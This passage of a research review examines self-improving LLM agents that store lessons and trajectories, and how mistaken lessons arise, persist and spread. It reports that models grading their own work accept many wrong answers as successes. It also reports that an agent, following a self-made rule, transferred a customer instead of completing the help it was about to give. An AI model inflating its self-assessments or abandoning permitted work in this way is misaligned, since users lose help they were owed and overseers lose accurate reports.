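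Leaving out one condition can distort a lesson. In WebShop, an agent on a page of search results has to click "Back to Search" before it can start a new search. One agent skipped this step, got an error and correctly worked out why. But it stored the lesson that clicking "Back to Search" is the only permitted action on a results page, which would prevent an agent that followed it from ever opening a product.

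Harmful guidance overlaps with the other three, since a distorted or misattributed lesson can also do harm. In one of the telephone tasks of τ²-bench, an agent failed to guide a customer through a setting. It then stored the rule that after three failed explanations an agent should stop troubleshooting and transfer the customer to a person. In a later task, a customer asked exactly which buttons to press. The agent was about to explain how to turn on data roaming, but then cited the rule and transferred the call, leaving six required actions undone. Zhao and colleagues didn't rerun the task without the rule, so they don't claim that the agent would otherwise have succeeded.

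Stronger models made fewer of these errors, but still many. For Evo-Harness on ALFWorld, the four error rates add up to 136% with Qwen3.5-27B and 102% with GPT-5.6 Sol, or an average of about 1.4 and 1.0 kinds of error per update, respectively.

### Correct lessons and successful attempts

Removing faulty lessons was not enough to improve results on unseen tasks in most of the configurations that Zhao and colleagues tested. They kept only the lessons that people had checked against the trajectories and found correct. They tested these in five configurations: ReasoningBank with Qwen3.5-27B on ALFWorld and τ²-bench, and Evo-Harness with GPT-5.6 Sol on ALFWorld, τ²-bench and WebShop. The verified lessons modestly improved recovery of the original tasks in all five. On held-out tasks, the final score was no higher than that of an agent with no lessons in four of the five.

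The researchers found that the verified lessons were closely tied to the steps and conditions of the original task. A true lesson, such as the location of the lamp in the Reflexion example, can be useless on other tasks.

They then relaxed the restrictions one at a time, using Qwen3.5-27B. In one version, the agent saw the verifier's full feedback on its failures, which in τ²-bench could include the exact actions it should have taken. In another, it could return to the environment for up to 20 turns to investigate what had gone wrong. Both changes raised held-out scores slightly over learning blindly from failures, and extending the investigation from five turns to 20 added little.

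Learning from successes helped considerably more than learning from failures, even though the agent was still not told whether its attempts had succeeded. It gave the highest held-out score on the four WebArena sites, and with SkillOpt on WebShop. Zhao and colleagues explain that a failure shows what went wrong, while a success shows a complete sequence of actions that works. After a failure, the agent still has to work out the rest of the procedure, even if it has diagnosed the mistake well.

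This comparison is confounded because the two versions used different tasks. For the successful version, the researchers picked tasks that the model had solved in all three attempts. Those tasks are easier, and they may also resemble the held-out tasks more closely than the hardest ones do. To separate the effect of success from the effect of task choice, the researchers would need successful and failed attempts at the same tasks.

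Other work is at least consistent with this. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, an agent collects its own trajectories as worked examples and generally improves on three sets of tasks, including ALFWorld, as the collection grows. Failures can be useful alongside successes, as they were in ReasoningBank's original experiments. Zhao and colleagues found that a mixture of both usually improved results less than successes alone, but their mixed stream also contained different tasks from the successes-only stream.

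### Reflections outside their original context

An agent that learns from its own attempts in effect chooses its own lessons, so it is hard to tell why one agent learns more than another. In *BenchTrace*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) therefore gave every agent the same recorded episodes. They collected 1,821 episodes from six environments, including ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and Jericho (a collection of text adventure games). Two language models marked the mistakes in each episode, and a human expert settled disagreements about the most serious ones.

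The first part of the benchmark tests reflection by itself. A model reads an episode and answers whether the agent could have done better, which steps went wrong and what the mistake was. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 each got all three answers right for fewer than 30% of the episodes. They had little trouble with the first question, but every episode contains a marked mistake, so a model can get it right by always answering yes. They had the most trouble diagnosing the mistake. Neither model is recent, and current ones may well do better.

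The second part tests whether the agent avoids a mistake after seeing a similar one. The agent first learns from an episode that contains the mistake, sometimes followed by several unrelated episodes. The researchers then place it in another episode, just before the point where an earlier agent went wrong, and let it continue. The failure avoidance rate is the share of cases in which it doesn't repeat the mistake.

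This measure can detect changes that don't show up in the task score. On Jericho, all the methods scored within two points of each other with Qwen3-32B. But ReMem, which reasons over its stored episodes and consolidates them, avoided the mistake in 43.1% of cases, compared with 30.1% for ReAct, which has no memory. A long game requires many correct decisions in a row, so avoiding one mistake rarely changes the final score.

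A partly correct reflection may be worse than a poor one. Huang and colleagues compared the models' three answers about an episode with what the agents later did, looking only at mistakes made in a single step. Agents avoided the mistake in 48.5% of cases when all three answers were correct, against 37.3% otherwise. But when the model found the right step, whether or not its diagnosis was correct, the rate was only 34.6%. The sizes of these groups imply that the rate was only about 21% when the model found the right step but misdiagnosed the mistake. This is a correlation across six quite different environments, and some of it may arise because certain environments make the step easy to find but the mistake hard to avoid.

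The clearest evidence about transfer comes from varying the source of the lesson. Researchers tested the agent with lessons from the test episode itself, from another episode of the same subtask, or from a different subtask in the same environment. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3-32B on Jericho when the test directly followed the lesson. AutoSkill stores its lessons as skills and keeps successive versions of them.

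| Method | Score, same episode | Score, same subtask | Score, different subtask | Mistake avoided, different subtask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no memory | 23.2 | 21.2 | 23.9 | 26.7% |
| Reflexion | 26.5 | 21.6 | 20.1 | 28.6% |
| ReMem | 25.8 | 23.3 | 21.8 | 40.7% |
| AutoSkill | 27.0 | 23.4 | 17.6 | 46.2% |

All six learning methods in the study beat ReAct when the lesson came from the same episode or the same subtask, but scored lower than ReAct when it came from a different subtask. Of the six, AutoSkill avoided the mistake most often but got the least done. Its lessons clearly changed what the agent did, but they seem to have interfered with the new task.

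One reason for caution is that each cell seems, judging from the percentages, to contain about 30 cases or fewer. Another is that the loss mostly disappeared once the agent had seen five or ten episodes. An agent that goes off task and achieves nothing can also score well on the avoidance rate, as long as it doesn't repeat the mistake. Huang and colleagues compute this rate with a fixed rule, which matched the verdict in 82% of the cases where a person and a language model agreed.

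Some agents became less likely to apply an early lesson after more episodes. EvoTest, which revises its instructions and retrieves past episodes, avoided repeating a mistake from an earlier episode in 48.1% of cases when the test followed immediately, but in 16.7% when nine other episodes came in between. ReMem's rate hardly changed, from 37.0% to 36.4%.

One reflection from *Detective*, a Jericho game, is to go north from the chief's office, investigate the mayor's home and stay out of the restaurant, where the agent will die. This helps only in that game. A second is to examine objects that characters hand over, read any documents and avoid exits that have led to death before. Huang and colleagues present the second as better because it applies elsewhere, but it is also close to what a capable model would do anyway. To improve results on unseen tasks, a lesson must be general enough to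 apply to them and specific enough to change what the agent does, and many lessons meet only one of these conditions.

### Agents that meet each task only once

In many jobs an agent can't retry, because resetting the software won't undo the effects of a sent email or a cancelled order. *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (Hu, 2026), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, studies agents that meet each task only once and have to carry lessons from one task to the next.

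Hu started from ACE, the system that adds separate bullets to a growing document. ACE does well on AppWorld, where tasks share the same apps and a lesson about one request often applies to another. On Toolathlon, a harder and more varied set of tool-use tasks, it didn't consistently improve on agents that didn't learn. Hu also tested two versions of ACE in which the part that writes the lessons keeps its own memory. Neither reliably improved on ordinary ACE, and with a smaller model one of them produced a much longer document and worse results.

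To understand the failures on Toolathlon, Hu audited 74 tasks that agents often failed, using an automated procedure that checked trajectories against the benchmark's internal files. The audit found problems with the benchmark in all 74 tasks, but found an agent mistake supported by the evidence in only 35. In the other 39, an agent that blamed its own behaviour for the low score would have learned a lesson the evidence didn't support. These tasks were the most likely to have defects, so the figures don't estimate how many Toolathlon tasks are faulty. They do show that an agent may not be able to work out what to change, even from an accurate record of its failure.

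In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) also had agents work through a stream of tasks once, but they repeated the whole stream three times. They used GPT-5-mini, which solved 54.8% of WebArena tasks without memory, and told the system after every task whether it had succeeded. ReasoningBank raised the average to 56.3%, but a difference at least that large would appear in about 23% of such experiments if the memory had no effect. Agent Workflow Memory lowered the average to 54.1%.

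Memory also made results vary more between runs. On 180 tasks from the code-sharing site, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. Chance successes and failures early in a run shape what the agent stores, and those lessons then affect the rest of the run. Most earlier studies of web agents report a single run, so a gain of four or five points could easily come from luck.

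The order of the tasks mattered even more. When Ye and colleagues shuffled them, agents with ReasoningBank did 4.5 points worse on average than agents without memory. The usual order puts easier tasks first, although users don't sort their requests by difficulty. In that order, the success rate starts at about 75% and falls below 40% after roughly 150 tasks. The easy start may partly explain the difference, because it gives the agent successes to learn from before it meets anything hard. This would fit what Zhao and colleagues found about learning from success.

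### Replacing the lessons with nonsense

Experiments of this kind compare an agent with memory to one without, so they can't show which part of the memory caused a difference. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, an earlier paper with the same lead author, Zhao and colleagues altered the content of the memory instead. They call an agent faithful to its experience if changing that experience changes its behaviour.

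The paper tests four systems, most of them introduced in earlier sections. ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet and G-Memory (a shared memory for a team of agents) supply both records of past attempts and distilled lessons, while ReasoningBank supplies only lessons. The paper covers 13 models, as its abstract states. Its description of the set-up mentions ten, but names six commercial models and seven versions of Qwen3.

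The researchers altered the retrieved text in these ways:

- They emptied trajectories or lessons and left only the sentence that introduces them.
- They replaced trajectories with ones from unrelated tasks, and lessons with general remarks such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion."
- They shuffled the steps within a trajectory.
- They corrupted lessons by distorting some of the words.
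- They replaced lessons with strings of symbols.

Success depended heavily on the trajectories. G-Memory with Qwen3-235B-A22B solved 78.4% of ALFWorld tasks, but only 47.8% after the researchers replaced its reference trajectories with irrelevant ones. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps of trajectories the agents had collected themselves lowered success from 75.4% to 47.0%.

The content of the lessons mattered much less. When symbols replaced the lessons in G-Memory, Qwen3-235B-A22B still solved 77.6% of the ALFWorld tasks. ExpeL with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 53% on HotpotQA with its own lessons and between 47% and 56% with altered ones. Larger Qwen3 models did better overall but were no more sensitive to the lessons' content.

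Perhaps agents ignore lessons because the trajectories already give them what they need. ReasoningBank provides a test of this because it has no trajectories. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the lessons lowered success on all four WebArena sites in the experiment. Replacing them with irrelevant remarks or symbols barely lowered success, and sometimes raised it slightly. The same pattern appeared with Gemini 3 Pro and two Qwen3 models.

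An agent can benefit even from lessons made of punctuation marks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the mere presence or format of the text may help. One plausible mechanism is that ReasoningBank's instructions make the agent think more before acting, since they require it to state at every step whether it will use each item. Dynamic Cheatsheet's prompt likewise raised a model's score on competition maths even when its document stayed empty.

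A trajectory shows the agent how to solve the task and also which commands the environment accepts and in what form. A trajectory from a different kind of task may supply the wrong commands. Some of the large drops may therefore come from losing examples of correctly formatted commands rather than from losing experience of the task.

### Three proposed causes

According to Zhao and colleagues, agents neglect stored lessons because of the lessons themselves, how models process a long prompt, and the choice of tasks.

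Many lessons are vague, and others don't fit the situation. On some WebArena tasks, an agent succeeded without lessons but failed with them. The researchers sorted these failures into three types: the lesson distracted the agent from the user's request, led it to rely on assumptions that didn't hold on the current page, or made it jump to a conclusion. On shopping tasks, distraction accounted for 79.2% of these failures with Qwen3-32B and 45.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

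In one of these tasks, a user asked how much refund to expect for a cancelled order, including shipping. One stored lesson was to avoid opening an order's details if the total was already visible, so the agent read a total from the list and reported $2,126.32. Without the lessons, it opened the cancelled order's details and gave the correct amount, $365.42.

To study how models process the prompt, the researchers estimated how strongly each part of it affected the output. They divided the prompt into instructions, lessons, past trajectories and the current trajectory, and calculated:

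influence of part s = the average, over the tokens i in s, of ‖∂L/∂eᵢ‖

Here eᵢ is the list of numbers that represents token i inside the model, L measures the model's error in predicting the output, and ∂L/∂eᵢ describes how L responds to a small change in eᵢ. The double bars give the size of that response. A part with a low value could change a little without affecting the output much. In the Qwen3 models, lessons had low values in every layer, past trajectories had moderate ones, and the current trajectory had the highest values in the later layers.

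This fits the idea that models favour recent events over earlier advice. But the researchers measured influence only at the agent's last action. A general lesson about planning would mainly influence the agent's early actions, and by the end its effect would be visible only through the current trajectory.

If timing is part of the problem, agents might benefit from consulting their memory when they need it. *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (2026) tests this with ExpWeaver, which lets an agent retrieve past experience during its reasoning instead of receiving it all at the start. The results suggest that how an agent uses its experience matters, as well as how it records that experience.

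Experience can add little on some tasks. For example, models already know many of the facts needed for question-answering tests. On 100 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, which combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, ExpeL with Qwen3-32B answered 62% correctly. After each of seven alterations to its trajectories or lessons, it answered between 63% and 65% correctly. Even altering the trajectories made little difference, so the result is weak evidence about lessons in particular.

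### What an unchanged score can show

Zhao and colleagues define faithfulness in terms of behaviour, but they mostly measure success rates, and behaviour can change without moving the success rate. Let g be the share of tasks that the agent solves only with the real lessons, and l the share that it solves only with the altered ones. Then:

change in success rate = g − l

If the real lessons make an agent succeed at 12 tasks out of 100 and fail 12 others, the success rate stays the same even though the lessons decided 24 outcomes. This is a realistic possibility, since the paper's examples include tasks that agents failed because they followed a lesson. In the refund task, the agent cited the stored item as its reason for not opening the order, so it used its memory, but badly. The abstract describes agents as disregarding or misinterpreting lessons, which allows for such misuse, but "disregarding"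 alone would be too strong a summary.

The experiments were also too small to detect modest effects. Several used about 100 tasks. With a success rate near 50%, chance alone can make two independent runs of that size differ by up to about 14 points (the 95% range). Running both versions on the same tasks narrows this range somewhat. A 30-point fall after a change to the trajectories is therefore too large to attribute to chance, but a three-point gain from a lesson would be undetectable in any one comparison. Repetition across systems and models partly compensates for this, since a large effect of lessons would have shown up somewhere.

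The alterations also differ in strength. In the paper's example of a corrupted lesson, the researchers replaced a few words with error markers, but the advice to look up an exact name when search results conflict is still readable. An agent that does as well with this version as with the original may simply be following that advice. Results with symbols or irrelevant remarks are more informative because those versions contain no advice to follow.

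An unchanged score doesn't show whether the agent ignored the lesson or read it but already knew what it taught. For example, a model that always checks for further pages gains nothing from a note reminding it to do so.

If meaningless strings of symbols do about as well as the lessons, the content of the lessons can't account for much of the average gain on those tasks. Researchers who report that a memory system raises success rates should therefore also report the score when meaningless text replaces the lessons in the same prompt.

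To find out whether an agent uses a particular lesson, researchers have to look at its actions. They could store a harmless but arbitrary rule, such as searching the shelves before the drawers, and count how often the agent follows it. BenchTrace's avoidance rate is closer to this test than a task score is, because it tracks one specific mistake. The customer-service agent that transferred a call after three explanations is also strong evidence that agents sometimes follow stored rules closely, including bad ones.

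## How mistaken lessons persist and spread

The customer-service agent that transferred a call after three explanations was following a rule from its own memory. Nothing marked the rule as a mistake, so it could cause errors in any later task where the agent retrieved it. The damage from such rules depends on how many mistakes get into memory, how closely the agent follows them, and whether they are copied into new memories.

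### How many failures a judge lets in

Many systems store an attempt as a success when a language model judges that it succeeded. An illustrative calculation, with made-up numbers, shows how many failures this lets in. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of real successes and 20% of failures. With the same symbols as for a single retry, a is the share of attempts that succeed, m is the share of failures that the judge accepts, and h is the share of successes that it rejects. The share of stored "successes" that are really failures is then:

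w = (1 − a)·m / [(1 − a)·m + a·(1 − h)]

If the judge accepts 90% of successful attempts and 20% of failed ones, the share of stored successes that are wrong depends on how often the agent succeeds. When the agent succeeds on 60% of its tasks, the judge accepts 54 successes and 8 failures out of every 100 attempts, so about 13% of the stored successes are wrong. When the agent succeeds on only 20%, the judge accepts 18 successes and 16 failures, so about 47% are wrong. Memory is therefore less reliable on tasks the agent usually fails, where it has the most to learn.

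Real judges can accept more wrong answers than the 20% in the example. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions and grade their own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 accepted 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. If the judge in the example accepted 41% of wrong answers, the wrong share would rise to 23% for the stronger agent and 65% for the weaker one.

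The formula treats a as fixed, but wrong records can cause new failures, some of which the judge will also accept. Asadolahi and colleagues model this by letting the success rate fall as w rises:

a = a₀ − κ·w

Here a₀ is the success rate with an error-free memory, and κ measures how much wrong records reduce that rate. For an agent that writes database queries, κ is estimated at about 0.38. With that value, the stronger agent in the example ends up with 16% wrong records instead of 13%, and its success rate falls from 60% to 54%. For the weaker agent, the model predicts eventual total failure, with every stored success wrong. That is surely too pessimistic, because the model assumes that bad records lower a weak agent's success rate by as many points as a strong agent's.

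On BIRD, a test of turning questions into database queries, the agent was right 54.0% of the time with a memory whose records it had graded itself, and 52.4% of the time with no memory. The correct records apparently helped slightly more than the wrong ones hurt.

A stronger judge may not help much if it makes the same mistakes as the model it is judging. When GPT-5.4 regraded Claude Haiku 4.5's answers, its scores correlated only 0.29 with the truth, and it tended to overrate the same answers Haiku had overrated. The scores of a verifier that looked up outside evidence correlated 0.76 with the truth, and its errors were almost uncorrelated with Haiku's.

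### Repeating what similar records did

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied what agents do with such records once they are in memory. They used three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini:

- EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital records. It retrieves four past cases for each of 2,392 questions.
- AgentDriver plans a car's path over the next few seconds. It retrieves one past case for each of 2,000 situations.
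- CIC-IoT Agent names the type of attack from measurements of network traffic. It retrieves three past cases for each of 1,200 samples.

Each agent started with 100 to 180 records, and the researchers compared rules for adding new ones. The strict rule, which stands in for a careful human reviewer, stores an attempt only if it matches the known correct answer or comes close enough. The coarse rule relies on a language model's judgement.

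They also tested two deletion rules on top of these. One deletes records that the agent has rarely retrieved recently. The other deletes records that the agent has used several times with poor results on average. The table shows success rates, with the strict evaluator deciding on deletions in the last two rows.

| Policy | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the initial records, add nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
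| Add everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Add what a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Add what passes the strict check | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| Strict check, delete records with a poor history | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |
| Strict check, both deletion rules | 42.9% | 49.8% | 63.5% |

Two of the agents did clearly worse when they stored everything than when they learned nothing. With the strict check and both deletion rules, EHRAgent ended with 248 records instead of more than 2,400 and was right over three times as often.

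Xiong and colleagues report an average gain of 10 points from selective addition and deletion over storing everything, but the gain depends heavily on the evaluator. With both deletion rules, their results work out to a gain of about 17 points with the strict evaluator and between four and five with the coarse one. Deletion can even be harmful if the evaluator is bad. When the coarse evaluator was used to identify which of the CIC-IoT Agent's records had a poor history, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, presumably because deletion removed useful records.

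The researchers attribute these results to what they call experience following: the more a new task resembles a stored one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output. This helps if the stored output was right, but an agent that retrieves a wrong one tends to repeat the mistake, which is called error propagation. The new output can then be stored as another example to copy.

The similarity alone is weak evidence of copying, because similar traffic situations call for similar driving and an agent with no memory would also produce similar outputs. A better test replaced AgentDriver's own past outputs with the correct paths while keeping the same retrieved situations. Performance improved at once, so errors in the stored outputs had been hurting it. The gap between using correct paths and using the agent's own outputs widened over time for the agents that stored everything or used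 the coarse evaluator. It closed under the strict rule, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own outputs than with the correct paths. This suggests that the most accurate example isn't always the best one to copy.

Xiong and colleagues also describe misaligned experience replay, where the agent retrieves a stored record because its task looks like the new one, but the record is a poor guide and the agent ends up doing something quite different from what it shows. For EHRAgent, the records that the history rule deleted fit this description. They resembled the new tasks about as closely as the records it kept, but the agent's new code resembled the code in them much less. Checking a record for correctness when the agent stores it can't catch this problem, because the record may be correct for its own task.

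According to *When Should Agents Remember?*, lessons often helped on tasks similar to the original but did harm on tasks slightly less similar, and broad, vague lessons did more harm than specific ones. Errors also built up as agents wrote one lesson after another, which is a reason to test lessons before storing them.

### From a lesson to a trajectory to a new lesson

Everything so far involves an agent reusing a mistake that is still in its memory. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang and colleagues describe a less direct path, which they call error reproduction. A mistaken lesson shapes a new trajectory, and the agent later writes the mistake into a new lesson drawn from that trajectory:

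old lesson → trajectory → records chosen for review → new lesson

Suppose an agent using the payment app that lists 20 transactions per page has stored the false lesson that the app returns the whole list at once. When a user next asks for a month's spending, the agent requests the list once, adds up 20 amounts and reports a total. Every command worked, so the judge accepts the attempt and the software stores the trajectory. After a few more such tasks, the model reviews the trajectories and writes a new lesson, which is to request the list once and add up the amounts. It may have done this without seeing the old lesson, because the trajectories repeated the mistake and looked successful.

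Deleting a mistaken lesson leaves in place any new lessons the agent derived from attempts that used it. Even if someone deletes those too, the trajectories of those attempts remain, and the agent can copy them directly or distil the mistake from them again. To remove the mistake, someone must delete or correct the derived lessons and keep the affected trajectories out of later reviews. This is only practical if the software has recorded which lessons were in the context window during each attempt.

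Wang and colleagues split the risk from a single review into three probabilities. Let q be the chance that the review includes a trajectory produced with a flawed lesson in the context window, α the chance that the new lesson is then flawed too, and η the chance that the software stores such a lesson. The chance that one flawed lesson leads to another in storage is:

P = q·α·η

For example, if q is 0.5, α is 0.4 and η is 0.5, this happens in one review out of ten. Deleting the old lesson stops it from influencing new trajectories, but the trajectories it has already influenced remain stored, so q can stay well above zero. Leaving all affected trajectories out of the review makes q zero, and rejecting every flawed lesson makes η zero. So, as Wang and colleagues point out, the formula doesn't imply that errors must persist or multiply.

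One study offers only thin evidence that mistaken lessons lead to more mistaken lessons. It examined lessons from six combinations of model and environment, and flagged a lesson if agents did at least five points worse on the held-out tasks where they retrieved it than on the rest. In most of the six, lessons with a flagged parent were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest gap was 55 points, for Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld.

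But a correct lesson can also be flagged. If tasks about heating food are hard, a correct lesson about heating will come up mostly in tasks that the agent fails, and so will any new lesson based on those tasks. Both will be flagged, although neither contains an error. The results also don't include the number of lessons in each group, so a gap of 55 points could be based on a handful of cases. The finding is consistent with error reproduction, but it doesn't show that flawed lessons cause the agent to write new flawed ones.

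### Keeping trajectories and discarding lessons

Wang and colleagues propose a memory that never stores lessons. Their design, Anti-Persistence, keeps trajectories and their outcomes, writes advice for the task at hand, and discards the advice afterwards. For each task, a selector chooses one of four ways to use the stored trajectories:

- Give the agent the trajectories as they are.
- Extract patterns of action from successful trajectories.
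- Write an overall strategy based on successful trajectories.
- Write warnings based on failed trajectories, with one success for contrast if there is one.

The selector looks up the results of up to ten similar past tasks and scores each option:

score = average reward + c·√(ln N / n)

The reward for a past task is 1 for success or 0 for failure, minus a small penalty if the agent needed an extra model call to write advice. Recent and similar tasks count for more in the average. N is the number of past tasks the agent looked up, n is the number of those in which it used this option, and c is set to 0.5. The second term is larger for options the agent has rarely tried. With ten past tasks, it adds 0.54 for an option used twice and 0.38 for one used four times.

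In an example the researchers constructed, the agent has to heat an egg and put it on the dining table. The selector chooses warnings, and the model reads three failures in which an agent tried to heat a tomato without picking it up, put a potato on the table before heating it, and searched the cupboards for a microwave that the room description had already listed. The model turns these failures into three rules, the agent heats the egg in six steps, and the software then deletes the rules.

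Wang and colleagues compared this design with memories that store trajectories, lessons or both. They ran three open-weight models through ten rounds of 50 training tasks on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, then froze the memory and tested it on held-out tasks. The table gives each model's average over the three environments. The last column weights the nine combinations of model and environment equally.

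| Memory | Llama-4-Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma-4-31B-it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ReAct) | 24.0% | 44.5% | 53.4% | 40.6% |
| ExpeL | 16.7% | 56.0% | 62.2% | 45.0% |
| AutoRefine | 29.6% | 50.7% | 59.8% | 46.7% |
| Lessons | 33.0% | 52.3% | 61.6% | 49.0% |
| Trajectories and lessons | 25.3% | 55.1% | 67.6% | 49.3% |
| Reflexion | 38.3% | 56.2% | 64.2% | 52.9% |
| Trajectories | 35.6% | 59.6% | 65.2% | 53.5% |
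| Temporary guidance (Anti-Persistence) | 43.9% | 67.5% | 68.2% | 59.9% |

Temporary guidance had the highest success rate in seven of the nine combinations. It also needed no more computation than the alternatives, at about 9.3 model calls per task compared with 9.5 for trajectories alone.

The paper's title claims more than these figures support. On average, every kind of memory in the table, including stored lessons, did better than no memory, but stored lessons were usually worse than the trajectories they came from. Adding lessons to trajectories lowered the average by about four points, but nearly all of that drop came from Llama-4-Scout, the weakest of the three models. For the other two together, the average was about 62% with trajectories alone and 61% with both, and Gemma-4-31B-it did slightly better with both.

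The two methods from 2023, Reflexion and ExpeL, performed quite differently. Memory could only come from training tasks, so Reflexion's notes had to help on tasks other than the ones they were about. They did this reasonably well, and Reflexion's 98.0% on ALFWorld with Gemma-4-31B-it was the best result of any method there. ExpeL raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's ALFWorld score from 70.4% to 88.0% but lowered Llama-4-Scout's from 29.3% to 7.2%.

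AutoRefine scores each skill by how often the agent succeeded when it had that skill, and regularly deletes the lowest-scoring ones. It still did slightly worse on average than the plain store of lessons. But it also retrieves and writes skills differently, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether deletion helps.

A more direct test of storage compared two versions of the new design that were identical except that one discarded the advice after the task and the other stored it for later retrieval. Storing the advice lowered Llama-4-Scout's success from 54.7% to 26.7% on ALFWorld, slightly below its score with no memory, and from 46.3% to 34.0% on WebShop. Qwen3-Coder-Next's success fell from 96.0% to 92.7% on ALFWorld and from 54.0% to 47.3% on WebShop.

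This is the paper's best evidence that storing lessons can do harm, but it doesn't show that the harm comes from the agent writing the same errors again. Advice tailored to one task may not suit the next, even if all of it is true. It also takes up space in the context window.

Something other than bad advice probably contributed to Llama-4-Scout's worst results. On ScienceWorld, with trajectories and lessons in memory, it averaged only 1.15 model calls per task and succeeded on 7.2% of tasks. That is too few calls to carry out a mistaken procedure. Wang and colleagues also suspect that it ended tasks prematurely, though they haven't established why. The extra text from memory may have interfered with its responses.

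The advantage over plain trajectory memory also depends on tuning. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, Wang and colleagues report scores for eight variants that use other values for the number of trajectories the agent retrieves, the number of past results the selector consults, and the speed at which old results lose weight. All eight beat trajectory memory on ALFWorld (86.0% to 92.0%, against 84.4%), but none did on WebShop (44.7% to 50.0%, against 50.7%), where only the default settings scored higher, at 54.0%. If someone chose the defaults after seeing results like these, the comparison overstates the new design's advantage.

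Discarding the advice doesn't completely break the loop either. The advice still influences the trajectory, which stays in memory, and the model may draw on that trajectory when it writes advice for a later task. In the payment example, an agent that stored no lessons could still learn from its own logs to read only the first page. The design also forces the model to work out good lessons again every time.

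### Deliberately wrong skills

Wang and colleagues also measured how a wrong skill affects an agent's performance when the agent first uses it. For AppWorld, GPT-5.5 wrote matched pairs of skills that had the same purpose, but one contained a correct rule and the other an incorrect rule. Qwen3-Coder-Next then attempted 30 tasks and succeeded on 23% without skills, 40% with the correct skills and 20% with the incorrect ones.

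The benefit of the useful skills looks clear, but the harm from the wrong ones is much less so, because three percentage points on 30 tasks is about one task. The agent may have ignored the wrong skills, noticed that they didn't work, or been failing most of those tasks anyway. The test also can't show whether errors spread, because the set of skills stayed the same throughout.

In another test, on WebShop, GPT-5.5 reviewed each new skill and let only the approved ones into memory. This raised the success rate of the memory that stores lessons from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the approved skills to Anti-Persistence as a permanent layer lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. Unless GPT-5.5 approved many bad skills, errors alone can't explain why stored lessons do harm. An approved skill that doesn't suit the current task can apparently crowd out or override advice that does.

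### Why agents can ignore lessons and still suffer from them

These harms seem to conflict with the tests in which strings of symbols did about as well as real lessons, because an agent that ignores the content of its lessons shouldn't be harmed by mistaken ones.

Part of the explanation is that Xiong and colleagues studied complete past answers, which agents rely on heavily, rather than advice. In the earlier tests, success also fell sharply when researchers altered the trajectories. A mistaken lesson can therefore cause lasting trouble even if the agent follows it only a few times. If the resulting trajectories go into memory, they can spread the mistake in a form that agents copy more readily. But if agents ignore most lessons, this should happen less often than the diagram of error reproduction might suggest.

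A success rate can also miss a real change in behaviour. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) looked at a single decision instead. He set up 256 imaginary tasks, each with two interchangeable tools, one of which had clearly worked more often over hundreds of runs. In the run of most interest, the agent used the better tool and it happened to fail. A model wrote a lesson about this failure using a lightly adapted version of ReasoningBank's instructions. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson, the full record of both tools and the result of the last run, and chose a tool for the next run.

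Averaged over 11 models, the agent chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases after reading that lesson and in 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note. All these agents had seen the same record, so the lesson gave them no new evidence. One possible reason, which Nakayashiki didn't test, is that ReasoningBank's instructions require the model to explain why a failed attempt went wrong and how to prevent the failure. This encourages the model to find a fault where there was only bad luck. A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no such effect.

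An experiment that only counted successes would probably not detect this. If the better tool works 86% of the time and the worse one 60%, choosing the worse one in an extra 11% of cases lowers the success rate by about three percentage points, and only in runs that follow a failure.

The models also differed a lot. With the lesson from the unlucky failure, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39.1% of cases, compared with 4.3% with the irrelevant note. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did so. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 had written in its lesson that a single failure was to be expected and didn't mean the choice was wrong. Since every model read its own lessons, it isn't clear whether the better models write more sensible lessons or are better at disregarding bad ones. An average over several models can hide serious harm to some of them, much as the average for stored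 lessons hides what happened to Llama-4-Scout.

The experiment has limits. It is the work of one person, the tasks are artificial, and the agent only had to name a tool. The lesson also restated the failure, so the repetition may have contributed to the effect along with the advice. Switching tools after a failure can also be reasonable, because the tool might be broken. The effect was about 18 points when the record left this possibility open, but only about four when it included a statement that failures were isolated events.

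Ignoring lessons is also risky, because an agent that ignores a good one may repeat its mistake. *DeepEdu-F* (2026), which describes a framework for agents in Vietnamese education, reports 142 confirmed failures in a run of 500 tasks. Of these, 115 resembled at least one later failure, even though the agent had been adding lessons in between. The count doesn't show whether the agent ignored those lessons or the lessons were wrong, and there was no comparison run without lessons to show how many other failures they prevented.

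## Testing, revising and deleting lessons

Most of the systems described so far store a lesson if the attempt it came from succeeded, or if a model judged that it did. But a lesson is a claim about future tasks, and one past attempt is weak evidence for such a claim. A more careful design must specify what other evidence a lesson needs before the agent stores it, and when the agent should delete it.

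Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution (FGSE), the method proposed in *When Should Agents Remember?*, sets the strictest conditions. It treats each lesson as a hypothesis and first tests it with a small experiment.

### Broad and narrow lessons

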